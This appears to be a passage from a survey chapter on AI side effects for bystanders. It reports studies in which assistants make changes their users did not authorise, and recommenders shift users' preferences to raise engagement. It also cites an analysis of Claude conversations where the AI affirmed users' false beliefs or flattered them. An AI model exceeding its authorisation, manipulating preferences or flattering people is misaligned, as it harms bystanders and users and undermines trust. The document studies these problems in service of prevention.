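| The assistant contacts others for its user | It asks colleagues for information | They spend time answering its requests |
| Separate users rely on shared software | Two sessions store data in the same cache | One user's data reaches the other |
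| The user's files contain information about others | Emails and calendars mention a friend | The assistant infers something sensitive about the friend |
| A microphone or camera picks them up | A note-taking assistant records a meeting | The assistant records people who didn't agree to it |

Chen and colleagues counted the roles that other people played in these cases. In 64 of 123, the person either received the assistant's messages or actions or had no direct contact with it. These figures reflect what researchers chose to study, not how often each problem occurs. The studies provided their own empirical evidence for 94 of the 118 risks, but 30 of the 58 studies were preprints.

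The researchers had built or tested a response for only 32 of the 118 risks (27 per cent). They only suggested one for another 70, and the review found none for the remaining 16. Some of the tested protections leave the decision to the user. In one headset system, software crops the camera images to remove some of the surroundings, then asks the user to confirm before it uploads them. A passer-by who is still in the picture has to rely on the user's judgement. Suggested improvements include a visible sign that recording is under way and a way for bystanders to opt out.

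An assistant sometimes deals with people whose interests oppose its user's. *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?* (2026) describes products that already negotiate bills, cancel subscriptions and make sales calls, and argues that researchers have paid too little attention to keeping such agents loyal to their users. An agent that tries to please whoever is on the phone may reveal the highest price its user would pay. But loyalty to the user doesn't protect the other person. A lower bill is a loss to the company, but it is the purpose of the call, so it makes little sense to count it as a side effect. Lying to the company's employee, or calling her twenty times a day, does harm that the task doesn't require.

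*Constitutional adapters* (2026) reproduces guidance on such conflicts published by Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. The guidance compares Claude to a contractor who builds what clients want but follows the safety codes that protect others. It also sets a higher standard for actions that nobody requested than for requested ones, and generally treats direct harm as worse than harm that a third party freely chooses to do with Claude's help.

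A designer can test for unrequested actions with the method from *Task Success Is Not Enough*. For each task, the benchmark specifies which changes the user's request authorises. A program then flags every other successful change in the log, without using a language model as a judge. One task is to move a review meeting to 11 o'clock. The meeting includes people from outside the organisation, and an assistant fails if it sends them new invitations the user didn't ask for.

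The assistants made unauthorised changes in 9.4 per cent of runs when the item stood mostly alone. The rate was 22.1 per cent when the item was part of something larger, such as an email thread or a series of meetings, and 21.0 per cent when related records existed in another program. Testing an assistant only on isolated emails would therefore underestimate the risk to other people. The rate also varied by model. DeepSeek V3.2 made unauthorised changes in 23.9 per cent of runs and GPT-5.4 in 7.5 per cent, although they met the user's goal about equally often, in 87.6 and 88.1 per cent of runs respectively.

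### Telling bystanders and letting them object

Bystanders can't object to an agent's action if they don't know about it. In *When Agents Act Unwatched*, Shi and DiFranzo (2026) examined 63 public documents about AI agents, including 46 research papers, to see what each clearly described.

| What the document clearly describes | Documents out of 63 |
|---|---|
| The tools through which the agent acts | 40 |
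| Records of what the agent did | 37 |
| Effects on third parties | 30 |
| A check before a consequential action | 6 |
| A way to undo or repair an action | 2 |
| A way for someone to challenge an action | 1 |

Only one document clearly described a way to challenge an action, and it was about AI design in general rather than a particular agent. Another 28 mentioned something similar without enough detail. One person classified the documents, and the selection favoured those with plenty of technical detail, so the figures aren't estimates for all agents. Companies may also have unpublished complaint procedures, but bystanders would have no way of finding them and so couldn't use them.

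Shi and DiFranzo point out that a colleague may see that a record has moved without knowing that an agent moved it. They suggest giving each action an identifier, so she can find the organisation responsible and ask for a correction without seeing the user's original instructions. They also distinguish repairing an action from retrying it. If an agent has cancelled the wrong passenger's ticket, a second attempt may make things worse.

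Bystanders also need records to get compensation. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) argues that liability can make an agent's owner pay for harm to outsiders only if someone can trace the harm to an actor. It adds that an agent can repeat a mistake before anyone notices, for example by placing forty orders. Limiting how many orders an agent can place without approval would protect outsiders even when the mistake is hard to predict.

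### A bystander check before deployment

Suppose a company wants to give one manager an assistant that books meeting rooms, which she shares with ten colleagues. Before deploying it, the company could check its effects on bystanders as follows:

1. List the people whom the assistant could affect, using the five routes in Chen and colleagues' review as a guide. Here they include colleagues who need the same rooms, guests who receive invitations, and people whose details appear in the manager's email. Ask some of them what they need to be able to do.

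2. Choose the reference and the acceptable losses before looking at any results. The company could simulate the same three months with the manager booking by hand and with the assistant. It could also add a simpler assistant that never makes repeat bookings, to see how much of the harm it could avoid while still helping the manager. Someone who represents the colleagues should help set the limits.

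3. Record each person's results separately. Suppose the assistant raises the manager's chance of getting a room from 80 to 98 per cent, while the colleagues' average falls from 90 to 85. This looks like a small cost, but if nine colleagues are unaffected, the tenth has gone from 90 per cent to 40.

4. Remove the assistant's permissions one at a time and repeat the simulation. If it can no longer make repeat bookings, the manager's chance might fall to 95 per cent while the tenth colleague's rises to 85. The company could then remove that permission at little cost. If it is considering another objective for the assistant, it should test that too, since Yang and colleagues found that the effect of a new power depended on the objective.

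5. Let the simulated colleagues respond. They may start booking rooms they don't need in case the assistant takes them first, which could leave everyone worse off, including the manager. A simulation with fixed behaviour would miss this.

6. Test the assistant on a copy of the company's calendars, with linked events, guests who have similar names, and people from outside the company. Flag every change that the manager's request didn't authorise. If the assistant never cancels a colleague's meeting in 300 independent runs, the true rate could still be as high as about 1 per cent (at 95 per cent confidence), so it should still have to ask before cancelling one.

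7. Ask a colleague who has never used the assistant to find out why her meeting moved and have it moved back. She should be able to learn who authorised the change, what the assistant did, and who can review her complaint. The company should also check that its records show where someone could have stopped the action and whether anything other than the assistant checked it. If the colleague can't get the change reversed, the company should fix the procedure before releasing the assistant.

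8. Repeat the check whenever the assistant gets a new permission, a new model or more users. One assistant that books three rooms in advance may leave enough for everybody else, but ten such assistants may not.

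## Limiting unintended changes in beliefs and preferences

A company can search its calendars for every meeting that an assistant moved, but the search won't show who still has the wrong location in mind. If the assistant moves a colleague's meeting and she misses the message, she will go to the wrong room, even though she can still use every room she could use before.

Klassen, Alamdari and McIlraith (2023), in *Epistemic Side Effects*, use the paper's title as their name for this problem. An epistemic side effect is a change in what someone knows or believes that the agent's objective didn't specify. They describe three types:

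- *False beliefs.* An agent can tell someone something untrue, do something that an onlooker misinterprets, or secretly change the world so that a true belief becomes false.
- *Ignorance.* A robot can put things where nobody knows to look for them.
- *Harmful true beliefs.* Bob thinks the mall is closed but would be safe to visit. It is actually open, and there is a pandemic. If his assistant tells him only that it is open, he may go there and get infected.

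In a talk also called *Epistemic Side Effects*, McIlraith (2023) argues that such effects may be more dangerous than physical ones, because people can see a broken vase and respond to it but can't inspect someone else's beliefs.

### Accounting for what people have seen

The considerate reward depends on how much the final state is worth to the next person. That value isn't well defined if she can't see the whole state, because what she does depends on what she has observed. Suppose the robot moves the plates to a new cupboard. She goes straight there if she watched the move, but looks in the old cupboard first if she was out of the room. The same kitchen is therefore worth less to her if she missed the move.

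Klassen and colleagues therefore use a value function that depends on her observations as well as the state:

reward on the last step = α₁ × own reward + γ × α₂ × expected V(her observations, final state)

They tested this in a simulated kitchen, with utensils in the corner cupboard and dishes in the right-hand one. The robot needs both to cook a meal. The next person can't see into closed cupboards and doesn't see what the robot does. She wants either the utensils or the dishes, and the robot considers these equally likely. The table shows how much reward she loses with each of three robots.

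| Scenario | Robot with the new reward | Robot that assumes she can see everything | Robot with only its own reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| She wants the dishes | 0 | 0 | 7 |
| She wants the utensils | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| She wants the dishes and checks only one cupboard | 0 | 0 | Can't finish |
| The floor is wet, and a sign warns her | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| There is expired food in a cupboard | 0 | 8 | 8 |

The robot with only its own reward puts everything in the corner cupboard because that is quickest. The robot that assumes she can see everything puts it all in the right-hand cupboard, where she could reach it in fewer steps if she knew it was there. The robot with the new reward takes 4 extra steps returning each item to where she expects it. It also walks around the wet-floor sign, which the other two knock over.

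The robot avoids even the loss of 1 in the second row because Klassen and colleagues set the weight α₂ to 4.01. If the robot put everything in the right-hand cupboard, the next person would lose 0.5 on average, which counts as about 2 at this weight. The robot therefore puts the utensils back only if this takes no more than two extra steps. At a lower weight it might have left them where they were, so a designer should expect minor confusions to remain even when the robot prevents serious ones.

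The expired food example shows a limitation of this approach. The next person would see the food but not that it had expired, so the robot closes the cupboard to stop her finding it. She avoids getting sick only because the robot keeps her ignorant. The reward has no direct penalty for false beliefs, so it would also encourage the robot to lie to her when the lie benefited her, much as a power-maximising agent may foster false expectations. Klassen and colleagues suggest representing people's beliefs explicitly, which would allow such a penalty. Penalising every change in belief would be a mistake, because people's beliefs should change when the world does.

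The experiments also relied on handwritten rules for how the person would behave. Standard logical models of belief don't account for people forgetting things or failing to draw obvious conclusions. Klassen and colleagues suggest that a language model might predict what people would believe in a given situation.

A designer can measure how much missing information hurts the next person by simulating her twice from the same final state, once with only her own observations and once with full information. If she does much better with full information, the agent should have told her something or left things where they were. This test wouldn't detect a harmless lie, so the designer should also record what she believes and compare it with the facts.

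### Predicting and penalising changes in taste

Facts can't settle whether a change in someone's preferences is an error. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) studies recommenders, programs that choose which posts, videos or products to show people. If some tastes are easier to satisfy than others, training a recommender to maximise long-term engagement rewards it for shifting users toward the easier ones.

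Their method predicts such changes before anyone deploys the recommender. It uses records of what earlier recommenders showed people and what those people chose. A neural network estimates a person's preferences from her history, and is trained to make estimates that predict her next choice. To predict the effect of a new recommender, the method has the recommender select some items, simulates which one she would choose, adds the result to her history and estimates her preferences again. It repeats these steps as far ahead as the designer wants to look.

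Estimating people's preferences requires an assumption about how preferences lead to choices, since nobody observes preferences directly. Carroll and colleagues assume that people usually choose items they value more, with some randomness. When they deliberately made this assumption somewhat wrong, their estimates were still close to the best possible.

The designer must then decide which predicted changes are acceptable. Carroll and colleagues define *safe shifts* as changes that the designer is willing to trust, and treat large departures from them as suspect. In one of their two versions, the person keeps her initial preferences. In the other, which they call *natural preference shifts*, her preferences develop as they would if a recommender showed her items at random.

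Suppose Maya's interest in gardening is 0.8 and her interest in politics is 0.2, and an item's score is her interest in its topic. A month of random items would change these interests to 0.7 and 0.3. A feed that showed her only politics would raise her interest in politics to 0.9, while a gardening feed would leave her interest in gardening at 0.8.

| Feed | Score with the preferences it produces | Score with initial preferences | Score with natural preferences | Sum |
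|---|---|---|---|---|
| Politics | **0.9** | 0.2 | 0.3 | 1.4 |
| Gardening | 0.8 | **0.8** | **0.7** | **2.3** |

Each score uses a different version of Maya's preferences because a recommender that changes what she wants can also change how she judges it. The politics feed is better by her new preferences. She wouldn't have wanted it under her initial preferences, but using those alone would penalise every change of mind. The natural preferences allow only the kind of change that random items would produce. Carroll and colleagues train a recommender on the sum of all three scores with equal weights. They describe this as hedging, since none of the three is a reliable measure of value.

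The researchers tested the method on simulated people. The first results come from training recommenders directly with the simulated people and evaluating them with those people's true preferences, called *oracle* training and evaluation. Short-term recommenders consider only the next step, while long-term ones use reinforcement learning to maximise total reward.

| Recommender | Current preferences | Initial preferences | Natural preferences | Sum |
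|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short-term, engagement only | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Long-term, engagement only | **7.49** | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Short-term, all three scores | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |
| Long-term, all three scores | 5.28 | **6.21** | **4.57** | **16.05** |

The long-term recommender trained only on engagement pushed almost everyone towards the same preferences. Training on all three scores raised their sum from 6.33 to 16.05, but engagement fell about 30 per cent, from 7.49 to 5.28. Carroll and colleagues call this reduction slight, but a company that earns money from engagement would probably consider it large. The higher sum is also weak evidence that people were better off, because the recommender was trained to maximise it.

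In practice, a designer would have to use the learned model of users for both training and evaluation. When Carroll and colleagues did this, the model ranked the two long-term recommenders correctly, but it estimated a sum of 7.17 for the engagement-only recommender, whose true sum was 3.36. Its estimate for the recommender trained on all three scores was much closer, at 15.15 against a true 15.52. The model therefore underestimated the problem most for the recommender that changed people most. A designer could use it to compare recommenders, but a good predicted score wouldn't prove that a recommender is safe.

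The team also built an incentive for manipulation into the simulation by making people with certain preferences more predictable. The experiment shows that the penalty can work when such an incentive exists, but not how often real recommenders have one.

### Deciding which version of a person should judge

A random recommender isn't a neutral baseline, because its recommendations reflect whatever is in the catalogue. If a third of the videos promote gambling, about a third of a random feed will too. Removing the recommender doesn't give a neutral baseline either, because people's preferences still change through friends, advertising and age. Many people also use a system because they want it to change them. A smoker who asks a coaching app to help him lose his taste for cigarettes would be badly served if the app preserved it.

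Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, represent a person as someone whose reward function can change, partly because of what the AI system does. In their main example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories. He dislikes this at first, but once he has seen them he becomes a conspiracy theorist who wants more. Each showing is worth −100 by his original preferences and +100 by his new ones. Suppose that doing nothing is worth 0. Over three steps, showing him conspiracy theories every time scores:

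- −300 if the original Bob judges all three steps
- −100 + 100 + 100 = 100 if Bob judges each step as it happens
- 300 if Bob judges all three steps at the end

Under the first measure, the system should therefore leave Bob alone, but under the other two it should turn him into a conspiracy theorist. The first measure looks right here, but if Bob started as a conspiracy theorist, the system would keep him one. If he later changed his mind by chance, the system would change it back.

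A system that serves people's initial preferences can also push them away from those preferences. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he will hate it if he becomes one. The system encourages him to write poetry and keeps encouraging him after he wants to stop.

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives and find that each can either lead to unwanted influence or stop the system from doing much.

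| Whose preferences count | How the objective can fail |
|---|---|
| The person's at each moment | It rewards making her easier to please |
| The person's at the end | It ignores every earlier objection |
| The person's at the start | It can lock in her old views, or push her into Derek's position |
| Those she would have had without the system | It can't help her improve on them, and still pushes Derek |
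| Hers at each moment, if the system leaves their development unchanged | It often permits only inaction |
| Hers now, looking one step ahead | It can favour clickbait that she soon regrets |
| One version that the designer chooses | Somebody has to justify the choice, and Derek's problem remains |
| Every version she could become | It often permits only inaction |

The last objective permits a policy only if every version of the person would find it at least as good as inaction. Among the permitted policies, it picks one that can't be made better for any version without making it worse for another. This resembles a rule against harming any of several people, applied to one person at different times. It allows help that both the original and the changed person would welcome, but in Bob's case it allows only inaction.

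Changing how far ahead the system plans doesn't solve the problem. When it plans further ahead, changing someone can be worth the time because the system has longer to benefit. But a system that plans only one step ahead may choose clickbait because it doesn't account for the trust it will lose.

Carroll and colleagues also argue that no rule based only on the numbers can always pick the right version. If Bob's story were instead about therapy that he resists at first and later values, the numbers could be identical, but many people would want the system to continue. Their model doesn't let people state which changes in themselves they would welcome, though they suggest adding this. For most products, asking people seems the best available starting point. A person could tell an assistant that she wants to become more patient but doesn't want it to influence how she votes. She should also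 be able to change these instructions, since otherwise they would lock in her initial preferences.

### Removing the reason to influence people

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, try to avoid deciding which preferences are good. They call part of the world *delicate* if it is hard to say what it should be like and deliberate influence on it can easily do harm. Political beliefs are one example. Their agent can still affect delicate things, but it gets no credit for rewards that it obtains by changing them:

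reward used for training = reward the action would bring if the delicate part developed as it would by default

For example, an agent might have to reach an ice-cream before it melts. The long way round earns a reward of 1. The short way earns 10, but a person is blocking it. An ordinary agent pushes the person into a river and takes the short way, because the reward is higher. Under the path-specific objective, the program calculates rewards as if the person had stayed on the path. The short way is still blocked in that calculation, so pushing the person gains nothing and the agent takes the long way.

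The agent may still benefit from harm it didn't intend. If the person falls into the river by accident, the agent takes the shorter route. Farquhar and colleagues consider this flexibility desirable, because the agent adapts to what has happened without having caused it on purpose. But it also leaves the person in the river, because the objective only removes a reason to harm them and doesn't give the agent a reason to help.

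The team also tested the method on a simulated recommender with ten types of user and ten types of article. Users' preferences were delicate but their loyalty to the service was not, so the recommender could still earn loyalty by making good suggestions. The team tried three ways of estimating how preferences would develop by default: assuming they stay fixed, assuming favourites grow slightly stronger, and simulating random recommendations. All three slowed the change in users' preferences without meaningfully reducing accuracy, and added less than 15 per cent to training time.

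Preferences still changed because the simulated users became more interested in whatever they saw. An accurate recommender shows people the same topics repeatedly, so it narrows their interests even if it has no incentive to do so. Even a random recommender caused some change, which is further evidence against treating random recommendations as neutral.

Farquhar and colleagues therefore say their method is safe only if the delicate part is *stable*, meaning that accidental influence is unlikely to do harm. They suggest political preferences may be fairly stable because they already withstand competing pressures. This seems optimistic for people who get most of their news from one feed. Stability is also hard to prove. Beyond a single step, experiments alone can't determine the rewards the method needs, so the designer has to rely on a simulation or further assumptions.

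A designer could use both approaches, removing the reward for influence during training and then measuring whether people's preferences change anyway. To check that the reward is gone, the designer could give a simulated agent an easy way to change someone's preferences and see whether the agent uses it more often when doing so makes its task easier.

### Changes among people who use chatbots

Developers often train chatbots partly on people's ratings of the chatbots' answers. Carroll and colleagues point out that this resembles letting the person judge at the end, because she rates an answer after it has affected her. A chatbot can then earn a good rating by flattering her or hiding information. Evidence from real use suggests that ratings have this weakness.

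In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude from one week of December 2025. The paper lists Sharma, who led the study, and McCain under Anthropic. The team looked for conversations that could leave someone with false beliefs, with value judgements that weren't really their own, or with actions that didn't fit their values. The paper defines disempowerment in these terms rather than as a loss of influence measured in bits. Under this definition, someone who forgets how to navigate by the stars after getting GPS isn't disempowered by it.

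A language model rated each relevant conversation as having no, mild, moderate or severe potential for each problem. Severe potential to distort someone's beliefs appeared in 0.076 per cent of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Most often, the AI agreed with what the user already believed, for example by telling her that ordinary events proved a conspiracy against her. Moderate or severe potential for any of the three problems appeared in about 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in under 1 per cent of those about software development.

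Sharma and colleagues also looked for signs of actual harm. In 0.048 per cent of conversations, users appeared to have adopted false beliefs, and some had acted on them by ending relationships or confronting supposed conspirators. In 0.018 per cent, users appeared to have acted against their own values, for instance by sending a message Claude had written and later saying it didn't sound like them. The researchers consider these figures lower bounds, because someone who regrets a message may never return to say so. The ratings are also imprecise. The model was within one level of human raters in over 95 per cent of cases, but on a four-level scale that still allows many small disagreements.

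Users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential for harm. This was also true when they appeared to have adopted false beliefs, but not when they appeared to have acted against their values, which they often regretted. We would expect this pattern if people can't tell that their beliefs have become less accurate. A developer that trained directly on such ratings would risk rewarding the problem. In a separate test, however, a model that Anthropic had trained to predict which answers people prefer neither clearly encouraged nor discouraged disempowering answers.

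The study can't show how much of this Claude caused. Someone who already believes that her neighbours are spying on her may start a conversation because of that belief, and nobody knows what she would have believed without the conversation. Among more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated, the share with moderate or severe potential rose between late 2024 and late 2025, but the cause of that rise is also unclear. Newer models may have contributed, people may have become more willing to discuss personal problems, or different people may have started leaving ratings.

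Experiments can separate these explanations by controlling which conversations people have. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) asked 53 people to rate how immoral various acts were, on a scale from 1 to 9. Each participant then discussed four of the acts with a chatbot that secretly tried to change the rating, and another four with a chatbot that avoided moral questions. When the chatbot argued for leniency, the average rating fell from 7.48 to 6.98, and was 6.81 two weeks later. When it argued for strictness, the average rose from 3.19 to 4.44, and was 4.67 two weeks later, though this comparison included only 26 people. Ratings didn't change significantly after the neutral conversations.

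This is better evidence that the chatbot caused the change, but the chatbot was following instructions to persuade, so the change wasn't a side effect. Unless the first rating was exactly 5, the chatbot also argued towards the middle of the scale, and extreme ratings tend to move that way anyway when people answer again. Teng and colleagues report extra analyses that rule out this tendency as the explanation. Picking the chatbot's direction at random for every act would have been a cleaner test. The researchers write in their summary that the effect grew over the two weeks, but the differences between the two later ratings weren't statistically significant.

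Some evidence concerns chatbots that nobody had told to change a particular view. Sharma and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Cheng and colleagues, which found that talking to a flattering model made people less willing to repair a real conflict with someone else. This harms someone outside the conversation as well as changing the user. They also cite two randomised trials from 2025 that found no clear long-term benefit to psychological health or wellbeing from sustained AI use.

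In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026), researchers randomly assigned people to discuss personal topics, impersonal topics or anything they liked with ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day over 28 days. Emotional support made up 43.1 per cent of conversations in the personal group and 9.6 per cent in the group that chose freely. The paper reports that such support shifts people's preferences even when they haven't chosen it. Random assignment means the groups didn't differ merely because lonelier people had picked personal topics. But everyone used ChatGPT, so comparing the groups shows the effect of the topic, not of using a chatbot.

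*A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) provides the missing comparison by assigning some people to the companion chatbot Replika and others to an activity without AI. It also examines whether people who see the chatbot as more human are affected more. The researchers couldn't assign people to see it that way, so any link could have other explanations, such as a stronger desire for company.

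Changing someone's beliefs can also be the purpose of a conversation. *Can AI Help You Get Over Your Breakup?* (2026) reports that people were less distressed after a single session with a chatbot designed to change how they thought about a breakup. Of those who used it, 61.7 per cent said they had a sudden insight, compared with 19.3 per cent of a control group that completed only the surveys. Any penalty on changed beliefs would count against this chatbot, even though its users had reason to welcome the change. But a new belief can feel like an insight and still be false, and people whose false beliefs Claude had confirmed also seemed pleased.

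Trials of this size can detect common changes but not rare, serious ones. Suppose 1,000 people each have one conversation a day for 28 days, and false beliefs take hold in 0.048 per cent of conversations, as in the Claude data. The trial would contain about 13 cases. If half the participants used an assistant that halved the risk, the researchers would expect about 3 cases in that group and 7 in the other, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

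A company with millions of users could run a much larger comparison. It could randomly give some consenting users a version of its assistant that challenges doubtful claims more often, then check their beliefs against the facts several weeks later. To study changes in values, it could ask people beforehand which changes they would welcome, and afterwards whether they approve of the changes that occurred. If the two answers conflict, the company shouldn't count the later approval as a success.

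## Preventing harm that many agents cause together

Testing agents one at a time can miss harm that appears only when many of them act at once. Suppose 100 agents share a computing service that slows down for everyone when more than 50 per cent of its capacity is in use, and a rule limits each agent to 1 per cent. If each agent uses 0.9 per cent, they all comply with the rule, but together they use 90 per cent and the service slows down. The same rule would prevent the slowdown with 50 agents and would be needlessly strict with ten. A limit on each agent therefore protects the service only if someone also controls the number of agents.

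This kind of harm already occurs. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) cites a case in which AI crawlers competed to download training data from small code-hosting websites. The crawlers' combined traffic resembled a deliberate attack and took some of the sites down.

### Why each agent's share can look negligible

Some harms are *additive*, meaning that each unit does the same damage no matter who causes it or how much others have caused. If the designer penalizes each agent for the damage it causes, the penalties add up to the total harm, so individual penalties work unless the designer exempts small amounts.

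*Threshold* harms begin only when the total passes some level, and an agent's share of them depends on the baseline. In the shared service, an agent that takes everyone else's behaviour as given compares 90 per cent use with the 89.1 per cent that the others would use without it. The service is slow either way, so the agent's measured effect is zero. The same calculation is correct for each of the 100 agents, so the impact penalty penalises none of them.

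Armstrong and Levinstein (2017), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, measure an AI's impact by comparing the world with one in which the AI was never switched on. They note that two AIs can each have a low impact, assuming the other is off, and still have a large impact together. They propose using this to get large, useful effects from cautious systems, but two cautious systems could accidentally do large damage in the same way.

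A designer could instead compare the world with one in which none of the 100 agents is running. This comparison includes the whole loss, but penalizing each agent for all of it would count it 100 times. The designer still has to divide the loss among them, and the Shapley value takes too long to calculate exactly for so many agents unless they are interchangeable.

A designer can check a design for this problem by running increasing numbers of copies in one simulation and recording the total harm. In the example, harm begins with the 56th copy, so a test with ten copies would not detect it.

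### Dividing a joint penalty among robots

In 2020, Saisubramanian and colleagues listed side effects of several agents as an open problem, because existing work had studied agents one at a time. Rustagi and Saisubramanian (2024), in *Mitigating Side Effects in Multi-Agent Systems Using Blame Assignment*, propose a method called RECON. Their main example is a warehouse where one robot carrying a large shelf down a narrow corridor does little harm, but several at once block the human workers. The method has four steps:

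1. Each robot works out the best way to do its own task, ignoring the others.
2. A central monitor calculates the joint penalty for the side effects of all these plans together. If the penalty is below a set tolerance, the robots keep their plans.
3. Otherwise, the monitor divides the penalty. For each robot, it looks at *counterfactual neighbours*, which are reachable situations that differ only in harm-related features that this robot controls, such as the size of its shelf.
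4. Each robot plans again with its own share of the penalty. Its task still comes first, so it reduces the penalty only as far as the task allows.

The third step uses this formula, leaving out a tiny constant that prevents division by zero:

b = ½ × (largest possible penalty + current penalty − lowest penalty this robot could have achieved alone)

blame = current penalty × b / (sum of b over all robots)

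Suppose the current penalty and the largest possible penalty are both 10. Robot A could have reduced the penalty to 0 by carrying a smaller shelf, but robot B could not have reduced it at all. A's b is ½ × (10 + 10 − 0) = 10, and B's is ½ × (10 + 10 − 10) = 5. A's share of the penalty is therefore 10 × 10/15, or about 6.7, and B's is about 3.3, even though B had no way to reduce it.

| Situation, with a current penalty of 10 | Blame for A | Blame for B |
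|---|---|---|
| Only A could have prevented the harm; largest possible penalty 10 | 6.7 | 3.3 |
| Only A could have prevented the harm; largest possible penalty 50 | 5.5 | 4.5 |
| Neither could have reduced the harm alone | 5 | 5 |

Rustagi and Saisubramanian correctly say that robots already doing their best receive less blame, but the difference is limited. A robot that could have prevented all the harm never gets more than twice the blame of one that could have prevented none. With one robot of the first kind and nine of the second, the nine together get about 82% of the blame. One of the nine may then take a different route for no benefit, if its task permits one.

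The feature that causes this unfairness also makes the method useful for threshold harms. In the last row of the table, neither robot would be blamed under a comparison that changed one robot at a time. RECON still divides the whole penalty between them, so both have a reason to change their plans. In the shared service, each of the 100 agents would get a hundredth of the blame. If they all then cut back as far as they could, much of the capacity might go unused.

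The monitor assigns blame for the original plans, but the new plans may cause harm in situations it hasn't assessed. Rustagi and Saisubramanian therefore also train a model to predict each robot's penalty in unfamiliar situations. One version learns from the original blame values alone, and another also learns from the counterfactual neighbours.

### How well RECON worked

The simulations covered the warehouse, a kitchen where robots had to keep food away from rubbish bins, and an underwater task where robots carried chemical samples near coral. All versions of RECON reduced the penalty more than the alternatives did. With 25 robots, it was enough to change the plans of some, starting with those most to blame. With 100 robots, the basic version took 4 minutes in the underwater task, 12 in the warehouse and 205 in the kitchen.

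Rustagi and Saisubramanian also tested the version that learns from counterfactual neighbours on two real robots making deliveries indoors. The layout made some side effects unavoidable.

| Method | Share of states with side effects |
|---|---|
| Task only | 40.3% |
| Difference reward, which changes one robot at a time | 38.9% |
| Considerate reward, adapted for several robots | 46.8% |
| RECON with learned penalties | **10.3%** |

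The drop from 40.3 to 10.3 per cent is large compared with the standard deviations of about 5 points. The poor result for the considerate reward is weaker evidence, because Rustagi and Saisubramanian had to redesign that method. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues designed the original for one agent that finishes before the others act. The redesigned version combined each robot's task reward with a term based on the joint penalty and that robot's blame.

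The simulations also provide little evidence about threshold harms, because they used a logarithmic penalty, which rises quickly with the first few robots and then levels off. With its constants set to 1, the first robot adds 0.69, the second 0.41 and the eleventh 0.09. Threshold harms follow the opposite pattern, as when a service works well until the 56th user.

RECON also assumes that the robots don't affect each other's movements or task rewards, and that the monitor already has a definition of which situations are harmful. The monitor could learn this definition from people's feedback, but if nobody has labeled a blocked corridor as a problem, the monitor will give it a penalty of zero.

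### Letting neighbours coordinate

In *Minimizing Negative Side Effects in Cooperative Multi-Agent Systems Using Distributed Coordination* (Choudhury, Saisubramanian and colleagues, 2024), the robots themselves choose a joint action. In one simulation, robots push boxes in adjacent rooms, and the noise is a problem only when neighbouring robots cross certain floors at the same time. An interaction graph shows which robots can cause a side effect together.

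At each step, a robot first rules out actions that would worsen its performance on its own task by more than a set allowance, or *slack*. It sends the remaining options to its neighbours, and they exchange messages to find the combination with the lowest expected joint penalty. One robot in each group keeps a record of how harmful the combinations have been. The robots don't have to reveal how they do their tasks, which could help if they belong to different companies.

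With six robots, this method removed about 60 per cent of the side effects. A version without communication, in which neighbours divided each penalty equally, removed about 50 per cent and used more of the slack. With seven robots, the coordinated method removed 90 per cent, but the robots used an average of 36 per cent of their slack, compared with less than 3 per cent with six robots. The seven-robot problem also had larger rooms, so the extra robot may not explain the difference.

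The experiments had at most seven robots, each with no more than three neighbours. The number of combinations to compare grows exponentially with the size of a group, and Rustagi and Saisubramanian argue that this kind of coordination becomes intractable in large problems. It also suits the shared service poorly, because all 100 agents affect one another and the interaction graph would put them in a single group.

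Both methods depend on feedback about harm that the agents can't see. *The Helpful Agent Problem* tests such feedback on language-model agents whose favours to each other can break an absent team's software. Choudhury and colleagues compared a message listing every recently edited file with one identifying the change that caused the failure. Their results suggest that feedback about later effects can help agents keep doing favours but in safer ways.

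### Budgets, prices and social laws

A *shared budget* limits the agents' total use directly. The service's operator could issue 50 tokens, each good for 1 per cent of capacity, and refuse requests without one. Agents that need less could pass their tokens on. The operator must know what level of use starts to cause harm and stop anyone from getting extra tokens by registering the same agent twice.

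It is risky to issue more tokens in the hope that agents won't all use them at once. If each of the 100 agents uses its 0.9 per cent half the time, independently of the others, the total exceeds 50 per cent about 14 per cent of the time. But copies of the same model may all respond to the same event, in which case they use 90 per cent at once.

A *price* works better when harm increases gradually. Suppose each percentage point of capacity is worth 20 to the agent that uses it, and the total harm is the square of the number of points above 50. At 90 points, the agents gain 1,800 in total and the harm is 1,600. One more point would add about 80 to the harm. If the 100 agents share the harm equally, the agent that takes that point gains 20 and bears only about 0.8 in added harm, so it still has a reason to take more.

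The operator can correct this by charging the *marginal harm*, which is what one more point would add:

price per point = 2 × (points in use − 50)

Agents keep buying while the price is below 20, so use settles at 60 points, where the benefit is 1,200 and the harm is 100. This method assumes that the operator can put a number on the harm. It also gives priority to whoever can pay, so an advertiser's agent could outbid a patient's. The payment doesn't compensate anyone for a slow service unless the operator passes it on. A cap is safer when harm begins at a sharp threshold, because the marginal harm, and therefore the price, is zero until use reaches that threshold.

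A *social law* is a restriction that every agent follows from the start. In *On Social Laws for Artificial Agent Societies* (1995), Yoav Shoham and Moshe Tennenholtz studied how to design laws that keep agents out of each other's way while still letting them all reach their goals. Traffic rules for robots are the standard example. In the warehouse, a law could make each narrow corridor one-way and allow only one large shelf in it at a time. Shoham and Tennenholtz showed that finding a suitable law is computationally hard in general, but designers can do this before deployment.

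| Approach | Communication while agents act | Central authority | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| RECON | None needed once the robots have their new plans | A monitor that knows everyone's plans and what counts as harm | Blames robots that couldn't help |
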